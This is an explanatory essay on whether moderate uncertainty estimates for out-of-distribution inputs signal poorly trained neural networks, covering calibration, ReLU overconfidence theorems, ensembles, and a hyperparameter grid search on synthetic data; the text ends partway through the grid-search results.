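# Hyperparameters and out-of-distribution uncertainty in neural networks: are moderate estimates a sign of poor training?

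## What the question means: uncertainty, unfamiliar inputs and training settings

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or particle tracks, into classes and assigns a probability to each class. It learns from labelled examples, called the training data. Its probabilities are most useful when they warn users that an answer is doubtful, and many users most want that warning when an input resembles nothing in the training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) and inputs from the same source as the training data in-distribution. Neural networks often give one class a probability close to 1 even when the input is OOD. How extreme the probabilities are depends partly on hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the size of the network. Some settings produce moderate probabilities on OOD inputs, and the question is whether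 they do so only because the resulting networks have learned their task badly.

Suppose two networks estimate the sex of a fish from its length and weight. Both learned from the same few thousand fish, all between 20 and 60 centimetres long. Someone now enters a length of five metres. Network A outputs a 99% probability of female and network B outputs 55%.

B's output looks more sensible, since nobody has any data on such a fish. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned about the same situation, in which an ordinary classifier assigns probability 1 to a point far from all its training data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, argued that a network should give high uncertainty on a completely different dataset, and used this as a test of quality. But the 55% alone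 does not make B the better network, because B may also output 55% for a fish of 58 centimetres, a length at which nearly all the fish in the data are female. In that case, its 55% for the giant carries no information. Choosing between A and B requires knowing how accurate each is on ordinary fish, whether its probabilities there match what happens, and how its output for the giant compares with its output for the rest.

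### From logits to probabilities

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds further adjustable numbers, the biases, and passes the result through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. The last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For two classes with logits z₁ and z₂ it gives

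p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))).

The probability depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 4.6 gives 99% and a gap of 0.2 gives 55%. The formula has no term for the number of similar fish in the training data.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. Giving the true class 99% gives a loss of 0.01, giving it 55% gives a loss of 0.60, and giving the wrong class 99% gives a loss of 4.6. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, explain that the function that minimises the expected loss is the true probability of each class given the input. This probability is the long-run class frequency, such as the share of females among all fish of a given length and weight. The result helps only where there are training data. No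 training fish was five metres long, so no term in the loss penalises any output for such a fish, and the network's output there comes from weights fitted to other fish.

### How settings leave a network poorly trained

Training starts from random weights and changes them in many steps. Each step multiplies the learning rate by the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and subtracts the result from that weight. According to Duarte and colleagues, steps that are too large keep overshooting the target, and steps that are too small may take impractically long to reach it. In either case, training can end with a high loss even if the network's design is adequate.

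Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. A moderate amount discourages the network from fitting chance patterns in the training sample. Too much keeps the weights too small to express the real pattern, so the logits stay close together and the probabilities stay near one half.

A network with too few units cannot represent the pattern (underfitting), while a large one can memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones (overfitting). This is only a tendency, since many very large networks fit their training data exactly and still do well on new data. Early stopping guards against overfitting by ending training when the loss on held-out examples levels off or starts to rise. If the stopping rule doesn't wait long enough for further improvement, training ends while the network still has much to learn.

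Bad training does not always show in the accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss rose because the probabilities it gave were getting worse. They also found that increasing weight decay well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy kept improving the probabilities. "Poorly trained" therefore has to cover both poor accuracy and poor probabilities, judged against what the data allow. If male and female fish overlap so much in size that even perfect knowledge of the frequencies would allow only 75% to be classified correctly, a network that classifies 74% correctly has learned its task well.

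### Calibration

That network's calibration deteriorated. Calibration is how closely estimated probabilities match the frequencies with which the classes occur. If a network is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that a network can have either calibration or accuracy without the other.

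*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a classifier is perfectly calibrated when its probability equals the long-run class frequency for every input. An experimenter can check this directly only in a synthetic test like the paper's, where the true probabilities are known. Under either definition, a good score on an in-distribution test set does not guarantee calibration on five-metre fish, because the test set contains none.

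### Two reasons for an even split

A probability of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Males and females may be equally common among 40-centimetre fish, in which case 0.5 is the right estimate however many fish anyone measures. This uncertainty about the outcome itself is called aleatoric. The uncertainty about the five-metre fish is called epistemic, because it comes from a lack of data and more data could reduce it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, distinguishes them by noting that someone who knew the exact class probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several classes were still possible.

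A Bayesian calculation separates the two. At first, we assume that every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible for the share of females at a given length. After we observe N fish of that length, s of them female, the estimated share is m = (s + 1)/(N + 2), with a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)/(N + 3)). With 500 females among 1,000 fish, the estimate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.016. With no fish, the estimate is also 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.29.

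Grefsrud and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why people expect 0.5 and high uncertainty far from the data. They also point out that the formula is biased. After a single female it gives 2/3, whereas the observed frequency, which is the unbiased estimate, is 1. A rule that reproduces observed frequencies cannot also return 0.5 where the data run out. Where data are plentiful, the formula's pull towards 0.5 is negligible, so a network can be both calibrated on familiar inputs and moderate on unfamiliar ones, but it may also achieve only one of these.

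Real networks may not behave like the formula. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, reported that epistemic uncertainty rises on inputs far from the training data and aleatoric uncertainty does not. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that this is misleading as a general claim about how a model's uncertainty will behave. They also warn against treating a model's uncertainty as a measure of its accuracy. People want epistemic uncertainty to rise on unfamiliar inputs, but this has to be shown for each method.

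### Three ways to get an uncertainty figure

An ordinary network outputs one probability per class, so a 0.5 might reflect either kind of uncertainty. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that epistemic uncertainty can be measured only if the model produces a distribution of possible outputs for the same input. Three popular methods produce such a distribution.

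An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use five networks by default. The average of the networks' outputs is the estimate, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty. If two members both output 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0. If one outputs 0 and the other 1, the average is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.5. Many studies measure disagreement with mutual information instead, which is the entropy (a measure of spread, in bits) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It is 0 bits when both members output 0.5 and 1 bit when one outputs 0 and the other 1.

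Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani proposed also leaving it on at prediction time and running the same input through the network many times. Each run uses a different random subset of units, and the runs replace the members of an ensemble.

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced evidential deep learning, which gets the distribution from a single run. The network outputs an amount of "evidence" for each class, and these amounts determine a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities. For two classes, zero evidence reproduces the no-fish case above (0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.29), and 500 units of evidence for each class reproduce the 1,000-fish case. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential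 Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls these cases "balanced and uncertain" and "balanced and certain". However, the evidence is a network output, not a count of examples. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) reports that the resulting epistemic uncertainty stays almost constant as the training set grows, when it should shrink towards zero. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) concludes that such uncertainty figures are relative, not absolute.

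Under all three methods, the standard deviation of probabilities with mean m cannot exceed √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.10 at a mean of 0.99 and 0.01 at a mean of 0.9999. If five networks all put the giant fish's probability of being female near 1, or all near 0, the estimated uncertainty is therefore almost zero, whatever the reason for their agreement.

### Level and separation

A report of better OOD behaviour may mean that the uncertainty estimates on OOD inputs are moderate, which can be checked without looking at familiar inputs. It may instead mean that average uncertainty is higher on OOD inputs than on familiar ones, or that the network's scores separate the two groups well enough to be used for OOD detection.

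The standard measure of separation is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The score can be an ensemble's disagreement or the confidence, meaning the probability of the more likely class. Four invented two-class networks, with confidence as the score, show how weakly level and separation can be related.

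| Confidence on familiar inputs | Confidence on OOD inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| always 99.9% | always 99% | 1 |
| always 95% | always 55% | 1 |
| always 95% | 95% on nine in ten, 50% on the tenth | 0.55 |
| always 50% | always 50% | 0.5 |

The network in the top row gives extreme confidence on every input, yet it detects OOD inputs perfectly with a threshold between 99% and 99.9%. The network in the third row is less confident on average on OOD inputs, but a user who relied on its confidence to detect them would miss most of them.

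AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and their level is easy to change without changing their order. Dividing all of network A's logits by 23 lowers its output for the five-metre fish from 99% to 55%. The likelier sex of every fish stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. With two classes, the ranking of inputs by confidence also stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change either. But a well-founded 99% on an ordinary fish also becomes 55%, which makes calibration much worse. Network B may be just network A with its logits shrunk in this way. Dividing logits by a constant is called temperature scaling, and Guo and colleagues recommend it for repairing calibration, with the divisor fitted to held-out data. It often works because much miscalibration is simply over- or underconfidence, as Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) observe in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural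 Networks*.

A network outputs 0.5 for every input if its logits are shrunk to zero or its weight decay is high enough to drive every weight to zero. On OOD data it looks perfectly cautious and matches the Bayesian estimate for no data. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie, and its accuracy is no better than chance. Yet if half the test inputs belong to each class, its expected calibration error is zero, since its confidence is 50% and it is right half the time. It fails the stricter definition of calibration, because the long-run class frequency at 58 centimetres is far from one half. A low calibration error therefore doesn't show that a network with moderate estimates has learned anything.

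This network shows that a poorly trained network can be moderate. It doesn't show that moderate networks are usually poorly trained, or that poorly trained networks are usually moderate, and the first of these claims can be true without the second. In a hypothetical group of 100 networks, 40 are poorly trained and 10 give moderate estimates on OOD inputs. If nine of those 10 are poorly trained, then 90% of the moderate networks are poorly trained, but only nine of the 40 poorly trained networks are moderate.

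Researchers also use "out-of-distribution" for a milder situation, in which the classes stay the same but the conditions change. Duarte and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learned cats and dogs from well-lit studio photographs and then has to sort pictures taken in a dim room through a scratched lens. Each picture still has a right answer, so researchers can measure both accuracy and calibration. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration gets worse under such shifts. Accuracy on shifted data does not measure uncertainty on unfamiliar data. A network that sorts the dim pictures very well may still be shown a lorry, for which neither class is right, and label it a dog with 99% confidence.

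## What mathematics says about confidence far from the training data

The training loss doesn't penalise a network's output for an input far from the training data, such as a five-metre fish, but the network's design still restricts how its logits can behave there. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as inputs move away from the data in almost every direction. The proof makes no assumption about how well the network has learned its task, so it is directly relevant to whether moderate estimates are a sign of poor training.

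### Straight lines outside the data

For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on, passing along its weighted sum plus bias unchanged, or off, contributing nothing. As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers. A chain of such steps collapses into one, so the logit for class k is

z_k = v_k · x + a_k,

where x is the list of input features, v_k is a list of slopes, one per feature, and a_k is a constant.

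A small network with one input and two units shows the effect. Let the gap between its two logits be

g(x) = −1 + 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 3).

Below x = 1, both units are off and the gap is −1. Between 1 and 3, only the first unit is on, and the gap rises with a slope of 2, reaching 3. Above 3, both units are on, and the gap rises with a slope of 0.5 without limit, because neither unit switches again. The probability of the first class is 95% at x = 3 and 99.9998% at x = 23.

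With more features, the switching points become lines or planes that cut the space of inputs into regions, with one linear formula in each. The number of regions is finite, because a finite number of units has a finite number of on-off patterns. Each region is also convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. According to Hein and colleagues, all this also holds for networks with convolutional layers, skip connections, and average or max pooling.

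If we multiply one fish's length and weight by a growing factor α, the point moves outwards along a ray from the origin. It cannot leave a region and return, because each region is convex and so contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Since there are finitely many regions, the point must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

This lemma does not give the distance at which the last crossing happens, but in practice it seems to be short. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) showed that the predictions of trained ReLU networks quickly become linear outside the range of the training data, and proved this for networks with two layers. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* that this happens because there are no data out there to make the network place another bend.

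They found similar behaviour with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in the Transformer networks behind language models. They trained a network of 64 GELU units to reproduce y = x² for inputs between −3 and 3. At 200 and −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, but the correct value at both is 40,000. Outside the training range, its output followed nearly straight lines, with a slope of 5.50 on the positive side and −5.93 on the negative side. The output was a quantity rather than a class probability, but a classifier's logits are also weighted sums of hidden-unit outputs.

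### From straight lines to certainty

In the last region, let k be the class for which v_k · x is largest. Putting the linear formulas into softmax gives its probability as

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(v_k − v_l)·x − (a_k − a_l))),

where the sum runs over every other class l. The constants a_k and a_l stay fixed while the other part of each exponent falls in proportion to α. Every term in the sum therefore shrinks to zero and p_k tends to 1. Whatever level of confidence short of 1 anyone names, some scaling factor exceeds it.

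The theorem requires that no two classes have the same slope v_k. If two classes do, the gap between their logits stays constant however far the input moves. The two-unit network above breaks this condition on its left side, where no unit is on and the first class keeps a probability of 27% however negative x becomes. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine identical slopes in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. The theorem also excludes the rare directions in which two leading classes tie exactly.

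Failed training can break the condition. For example, the network in the previous section whose weights had all decayed to zero has identical rows everywhere. Rocha and colleagues found a milder case. Of the 15 GELU networks they trained with different widths and starting weights, 14 grew without limit on both sides, while the other levelled off on one side and had the worst fit in its group. This is only one network fitting one curve, but it hints that the theorem may not apply to some poorly trained networks.

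The five-metre fish differs from the others in length, but its weight may be ordinary. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that confidence also tends to 1 when a single feature grows and the rest stay fixed. This result requires stricter conditions. In the last region, every feature must affect every logit, and the growing feature must affect each logit differently. In the paper's two-feature illustration, about 6.3% of the plotted points failed the first condition.

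The theorem doesn't apply to images, because pixel values have an upper limit and so an image can't be scaled indefinitely. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they clipped the scaled images back to the permitted range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence on nearly all of them. On ordinary noise images, average confidence was lower, at 46% for the digit network and 83% for the CIFAR-10 network. High confidence on unfamiliar images is therefore common, but the theorem doesn't make it inevitable.

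### Distance and the quality of training

The theorem applies to both good and bad ReLU networks, and normally even to an untrained network with random weights. Networks differ in how far from the data an input must be before their confidence becomes extreme. Suppose the gap between two logits equals a slope multiplied by the distance from the data.

| Distance | Probability with slope 0.05 | Probability with slope 0.0005 |
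|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.512 |
| 1,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.622 |
| 10,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.993 |

Too much weight decay, or training that stops too soon, can leave a network with small slopes. Such a network gives a moderate estimate at a distance of 1,000 but an extreme one at 10,000. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent extreme estimates either. In this simple model, dividing the logits by 23 makes the network reach any given confidence 23 times farther out.

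When a ReLU network gives moderate estimates on OOD inputs, this normally shows only that its estimates are moderate at the distances tested. Grefsrud and colleagues placed their two sets of OOD points at 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units from the centre of their data. A network with a slope of 0.0005 would give moderate estimates on both sets.

A well-trained network often needs steep slopes inside the data. If the share of females rises from 50% to 95% over 30 units, a network that fits this needs a logit gap that rises from 0 to 2.9, a slope of about 0.1 per unit. If that slope continues beyond the data, the predicted probability of female exceeds 0.9999 within another 100 units.

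But a ReLU network's estimates far from the data depend on its slope at the edge of the data, where the class frequencies may have levelled off. Suppose the share of females settles at 70% well before the data end. A well-trained network is then almost flat at the edge. With a leftover slope of 0.0005, it would give 79% at a distance of 1,000, even though it had learned its task well. The mathematics therefore gives a reason, only when class frequencies are still changing at the edge of the data, to expect well-trained ReLU networks to give extreme estimates at moderate distances.

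### Designs whose outputs level off

Other designs behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network builds its logits from bumps centred on the training examples:

z_k(x) = Σ w_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where x_l is the l-th training example, w_kl is a weight, and γ controls how narrow the bumps are. Far from every example all the bumps vanish, all the logits approach zero, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

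(1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)),

where A measures how much the weights differ between classes. With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, every input more than 2.5 units from the nearest example gets a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. This holds however well or badly the network has learned, so a moderate estimate far from the data reveals nothing about the training of an RBF network.

Bounded activation functions, such as tanh, stop the logits from growing without limit. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that a tanh network extrapolates like a constant, but that constant need not be moderate. If 20 units have all reached their limits and each adds 0.5 to the logit gap, the gap is 10 and the probability is 0.99995. Rocha and colleagues saw a similar overshoot when they fitted y = x² with sigmoid units, which are also bounded. The network levelled off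 near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value in the training range was 9.

This may be why bounded activations have a mixed record. In the experiments in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), sigmoid networks stayed overconfident far outside the data, whereas with sine and cosine activations uncertainty rose sharply just beyond the data's edge. Accuracy varied little between activation functions, so the choice of activation can change OOD uncertainty a great deal without noticeably changing accuracy. Grefsrud and colleagues also tried tanh and did not find it a reliable remedy.

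Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread for each input, also limits growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) considers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent on a squared-error loss. It proves that one such layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In the paper's tests on finite networks, outputs continued the trend at the edge of the data without layer normalisation and quickly flattened out with it.

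The guarantee depends on the training procedure as well as the design. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that no single bound holds for every set of weights that minimises the training loss. As with tanh, a bounded output can still correspond to a probability very near 1.

Rocha and colleagues claim endless growth only for networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, because networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, often drift towards a constant prediction instead.

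### Moderate averages from extreme members

An ensemble can give a moderate estimate even when none of its members does. Suppose 20 ReLU networks receive an input so far from the training data that each outputs a probability of almost exactly 0 or 1. If 14 output 1 and 6 output 0, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46. Moving the input farther in the same direction barely changes these values, because each network's output is already close to its limit.

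Ulmer and Cinà proved a more general version of this result. As one input feature grows, the highest average class probability, the variance between ensemble members, the entropy of the average prediction and the mutual information all approach fixed values. They conclude that these measures cannot reliably detect OOD inputs, because the networks extend a level of certainty from familiar regions to unfamiliar ones.

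That conclusion is a little stronger than the theorem supports. A fixed value is useless for detection only if familiar inputs get similar values. When all 20 members agree, the standard deviation is 0, as it would be for an easy, familiar fish. When they split 14 to 6, it is 0.46, which would stand out if the members agree on most familiar fish. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that the level at which uncertainty settles appears to depend on how much the members disagree. In their experiments, an ensemble trained to encourage diversity had fewer large areas of uniform uncertainty than an ordinary one.

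The average alone doesn't show why an ensemble's estimate is moderate. It would also be 0.7 if all 20 members output 0.7. Small slopes would produce that agreement, and poor training is one possible cause of small slopes. The split requires members with slopes steep enough to give extreme outputs, but in opposite directions. Examining the members one by one shows why the ensemble is moderate.

Disagreement also does not prove that the members are poorly trained. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) constructed 1,000 settings of a small ReLU network's inner weights to fit the training data equally well. Their predictions for a new input still clearly differed. Because the weights were constructed, and for a regression task, the result shows that good networks can disagree but not how often they do. In an experiment on synthetic data with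 settings chosen beforehand, Grefsrud and colleagues found only one ensemble whose members diverged on OOD inputs, which they regard as unusual for a well-trained ensemble.

### What the estimate should be without data

The earlier formula, which gives 0.5 without data, rests on a uniform prior, under which every share of females is equally plausible. The general version starts from a Beta prior, which acts as if someone had already seen a females and a males. After s females among N fish, the estimate and its standard deviation are

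m = (s + a) / (N + 2a) and √(m(1 − m) / (N + 2a + 1)).

Setting a = 1 gives the uniform prior, and a larger a pulls the estimate closer to 0.5. If the true share is ν, the average estimate over all possible samples of N fish is (Nν + a)/(N + 2a). For a true share of 0.9 and a = 1, this average is 0.83 with 10 fish and 0.899 with 1,000. Only a = 0 makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true share for every sample size and every true share.

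With a = 0 and no fish, the formula becomes 0/0. No other formula can solve this, because without data any rule must return a fixed number, and no fixed number can match every possible true share. Using the observed frequency where there are fish and 0.5 where there are none would make the estimate jump between 0, 0.5 and 1, because length is continuous and most exact lengths have one fish or none. A smooth rule that returns 0.5 without data must have some bias where data are sparse. Grefsrud and colleagues therefore recommend judging calibration where data are plentiful and treating behaviour elsewhere separately.

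After a single female is observed, the prior with a = 0 gives an estimate of 1 with a standard deviation of 0. An ensemble of ReLU networks that all agree gives the same result far from the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against reading a prior into a method after the fact, though they find it tempting to conclude that neural networks behave as if they had the a = 0 prior.

The formula also shows that there is no single correct amount of uncertainty without data. With N = 0, the standard deviation is 0.5/√(2a + 1), which is 0.289 for the uniform prior (a = 1) and 0.109 for a = 10. The 14–6 ensemble's standard deviation of 0.46 is higher than both, but that doesn't automatically make it better.

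### Changing the training or the architecture

Hein and colleagues trained networks explicitly to give moderate estimates. Half of each training batch consisted of noise images, and the loss penalised high confidence on the most confident input that a search could find near each one. Test error on CIFAR-10 was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for ordinary training. Average confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, and AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.98. These networks were both moderate and well trained, but they were moderate only because the loss rewarded it directly. Confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100 did not fall at all. Noise images still reached 99.9% confidence when scaled up far enough, as the theorem requires, although the median scaling factor needed rose from 8 to 45.

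Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, left the trained network as it was and put a Gaussian distribution around its weights. Doing this for the last layer alone is enough. If the slope of the logit gap has mean m and standard deviation s, the probability at distance d is roughly

σ(m·d / √(1 + (π/8)·s²·d²)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

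The numerator and denominator both eventually grow in proportion to d, so the ratio levels off. If m and s are both 0.05, the probability never exceeds 0.84. At a distance of 100 it is 0.82, while the ordinary network gives 0.993. But if s is 0.005, the limit is above 0.999999, so the method does not guarantee a moderate estimate.

In this approximation, the predicted class stays the same for every input, so moderating confidence doesn't reduce accuracy, but it may worsen calibration. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig show that a wider prior on the weights lowers confidence both far from the training data and on inputs similar to it, where it can make the network underconfident.

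The uncertainty has to grow faster than the logit gap for the prediction to reach an even split. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) achieved this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* by adding the equivalent of infinitely many ReLU units, whose combined variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance d from it. The standard deviation then grows as d^1.5 while the gap grows as d, so the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation shrinks towards zero and the classes approach equal probability. This method, too, works on an already trained network.

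Other researchers add a component that recognises unfamiliar inputs. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a classifier with a second network that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, with a proof that the combined confidence falls as inputs move away from the data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, gave the classifier an extra class for OOD inputs. The logit for this class is a weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden layer's values, with positive weights. Those values grow linearly along a ray, so the extra logit grows quadratically and eventually exceeds the others. For example, if the leading class has a logit of 0.05d at distance d and the extra class has 0.001d² − 10, the extra class has negligible probability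 at a distance of 20, the same probability as the leading class at about 128, and nearly all the probability at 200.

Rashid and colleagues tested this method, PreLoad, on noise images multiplied by 10,000 and on realistic unfamiliar images. They compared it with an ordinary network, with outlier exposure (training the network to give uniform probabilities on a collection of unrelated images) and with a network that has an extra class with an ordinary linear logit. For CIFAR-10, the table gives the percentage of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

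| Method | Scaled noise | Realistic OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100 | 51.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 100 | 11.7 |
| Extra class, linear logit | 20 | 5.7 |
| Extra class, squared values (PreLoad) | 0 | 6.0 |

On scaled noise, only the squared values remove the problem completely. They make no clear difference on realistic images, which are not far enough from the training data for growth rates to matter. Most of the improvement over the ordinary network on realistic images probably comes from the unrelated images that the other three methods use in training. PreLoad succeeds on scaled noise without giving a moderate estimate, since it assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the extra class.

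## What the grid search shows, and what it cannot show

A network may give a moderate estimate far from its data because its logits are nearly flat there, because it averages members that give extreme estimates, or because its design stops the logits from growing. We cannot determine mathematically how often each of these happens in practice, or how well such networks have learned their task. Grefsrud and colleagues investigated these questions with a grid search, training a model for every combination of a few values of each hyperparameter. They then compared each model's OOD estimates with its performance on ordinary data.

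The data were synthetic, with two features, two classes and known long-run class frequencies. In the two main datasets, A and B, these frequencies depend only on the distance from the centre. The data thin out at about 30 units in A and 20 in B. The training sets held between 250 and 10,000 points.

The grid covered ordinary ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, evidential deep learning, and ensembles with conflictual loss, a method from Fellaji and colleagues. Conflictual loss trains half of an ensemble's members as if every example also belonged partly to class 1, and the other half as if every example also belonged partly to class 2. The members should agree only where the real data outweigh these invented labels.

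### The settings

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 |
| Weight decay | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 |
| Network size | 1 hidden layer of 20 nodes, 3 of 200, 8 of 2,000 |
| Bias weight (conflictual loss only) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Annealing coefficient (evidential only) | 0.0002, 0.002, 0.02 |
| Dropout rate (Monte Carlo dropout only) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 |

The bias weight sets how much the invented labels count. The annealing coefficient sets the strength of a penalty on misplaced evidence, and this penalty grows during training. The paper lists 0.0002 twice among the coefficient's values but reports 0.002 as the best choice, so the middle value is presumably 0.002.

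The three shared settings give 27 combinations, and a fourth setting raises the number to 81. For each combination, Grefsrud and colleagues trained one ensemble of 20 networks or, for the evidential and dropout methods, 20 separate networks. Ensembles of 5 or 50 members gave much the same results as ensembles of 20.

Counting weights and biases, the small network has 102 trainable parameters, the medium one about 81,000 and the large one about 28 million, so each size is hundreds of times larger than the last.

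### Reading the charts

Each method has its own set of bar charts, with the number of training points on the horizontal axis and network size shown by colour. The four rows of charts show accuracy on 5,000 held-out points, Wasserstein distance (a measure of calibration), average OOD probability of class 1 and average OOD uncertainty. The OOD points in these charts all lie 700 to 1,000 units from the centre.

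A classifier that knew the true frequencies could get 73.82% of the held-out points right in dataset A and 73.88% in dataset B. Grefsrud and colleagues call any network below 70% very poorly fitted, even if it had only 250 training points. Guessing gives 50%, so a network at 70% has achieved about 84% of the possible improvement over guessing, and the threshold excludes serious failures but not mediocre networks.

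Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 an estimate falls, whereas the Wasserstein distance compares the whole collection of estimated probabilities with the true ones. It is computed by sorting both lists, pairing them off in order and averaging the absolute differences. Suppose the true frequency is 0.2 for half the inputs and 0.8 for the rest. A network that always outputs 0.5 can have an expected calibration error of zero, but its Wasserstein distance is 0.3. The Wasserstein distance still has to be read alongside accuracy, because it is also zero for a network that outputs 0.8 where the truth is 0.2 and 0.2 where it is 0.8, even though that network is only 20% accurate.

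The thin lines on the bars run from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile across runs, including runs with different weight decays. For the evidential and dropout methods, each bar should summarise 60 networks, 20 for each of three weight decays. For the ensemble methods, each bar should summarise only three ensembles, so the line is practically the range of three values. The row for uncertainty, not this line, shows how much the 20 members of an ensemble disagree.

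The charts also don't show every combination. Those for conflictual loss and dropout cover only a learning rate of 0.001, and those for evidential learning cover only 0.0001.

### Results for ordinary ensembles

Some settings produced moderate probabilities and high uncertainty on OOD points. Grefsrud and colleagues report that these settings tend to have lower accuracy and larger Wasserstein distances. The remaining settings gave extreme probabilities and almost no uncertainty.

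Learning rate made a large difference, and larger networks needed smaller learning rates. Wang and Aitchison (2024) explain why in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, drawing on earlier theory. The grid search trained every network with AdamW, an algorithm that rescales the slope of the loss so that each weight changes by roughly the learning rate at each step. A node in a wider layer adds up more inputs, and the changes to its weights tend to push its output in the same direction, so the output changes in proportion to the width multiplied by the learning rate. A layer ten times as wide therefore needs a learning rate about ten times smaller. *Hyperparameter Transfer in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same trend in networks that process graphs.

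The grid varies both width and learning rate by factors of ten. If a learning rate of 0.01 suits the small network, then by this rule 0.001 suits the medium one and 0.0001 the large one. Only three of the nine combinations would then be well matched, and in two the learning rate would be off by a factor of 100. Real networks tolerate more mismatch than the rule implies, but a grid like this is bound to contain some badly trained networks.

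The small network with the lowest learning rate is an extreme case. With 250 training points in batches of 128, each pass through the data (an epoch) takes two steps, so the maximum of 200 epochs gives 400 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight can move by only about 0.04 in total. Grefsrud and colleagues describe 200 epochs as substantially more than the networks needed. That may well be true in general, but in this case the weights could hardly move from their random starting values.

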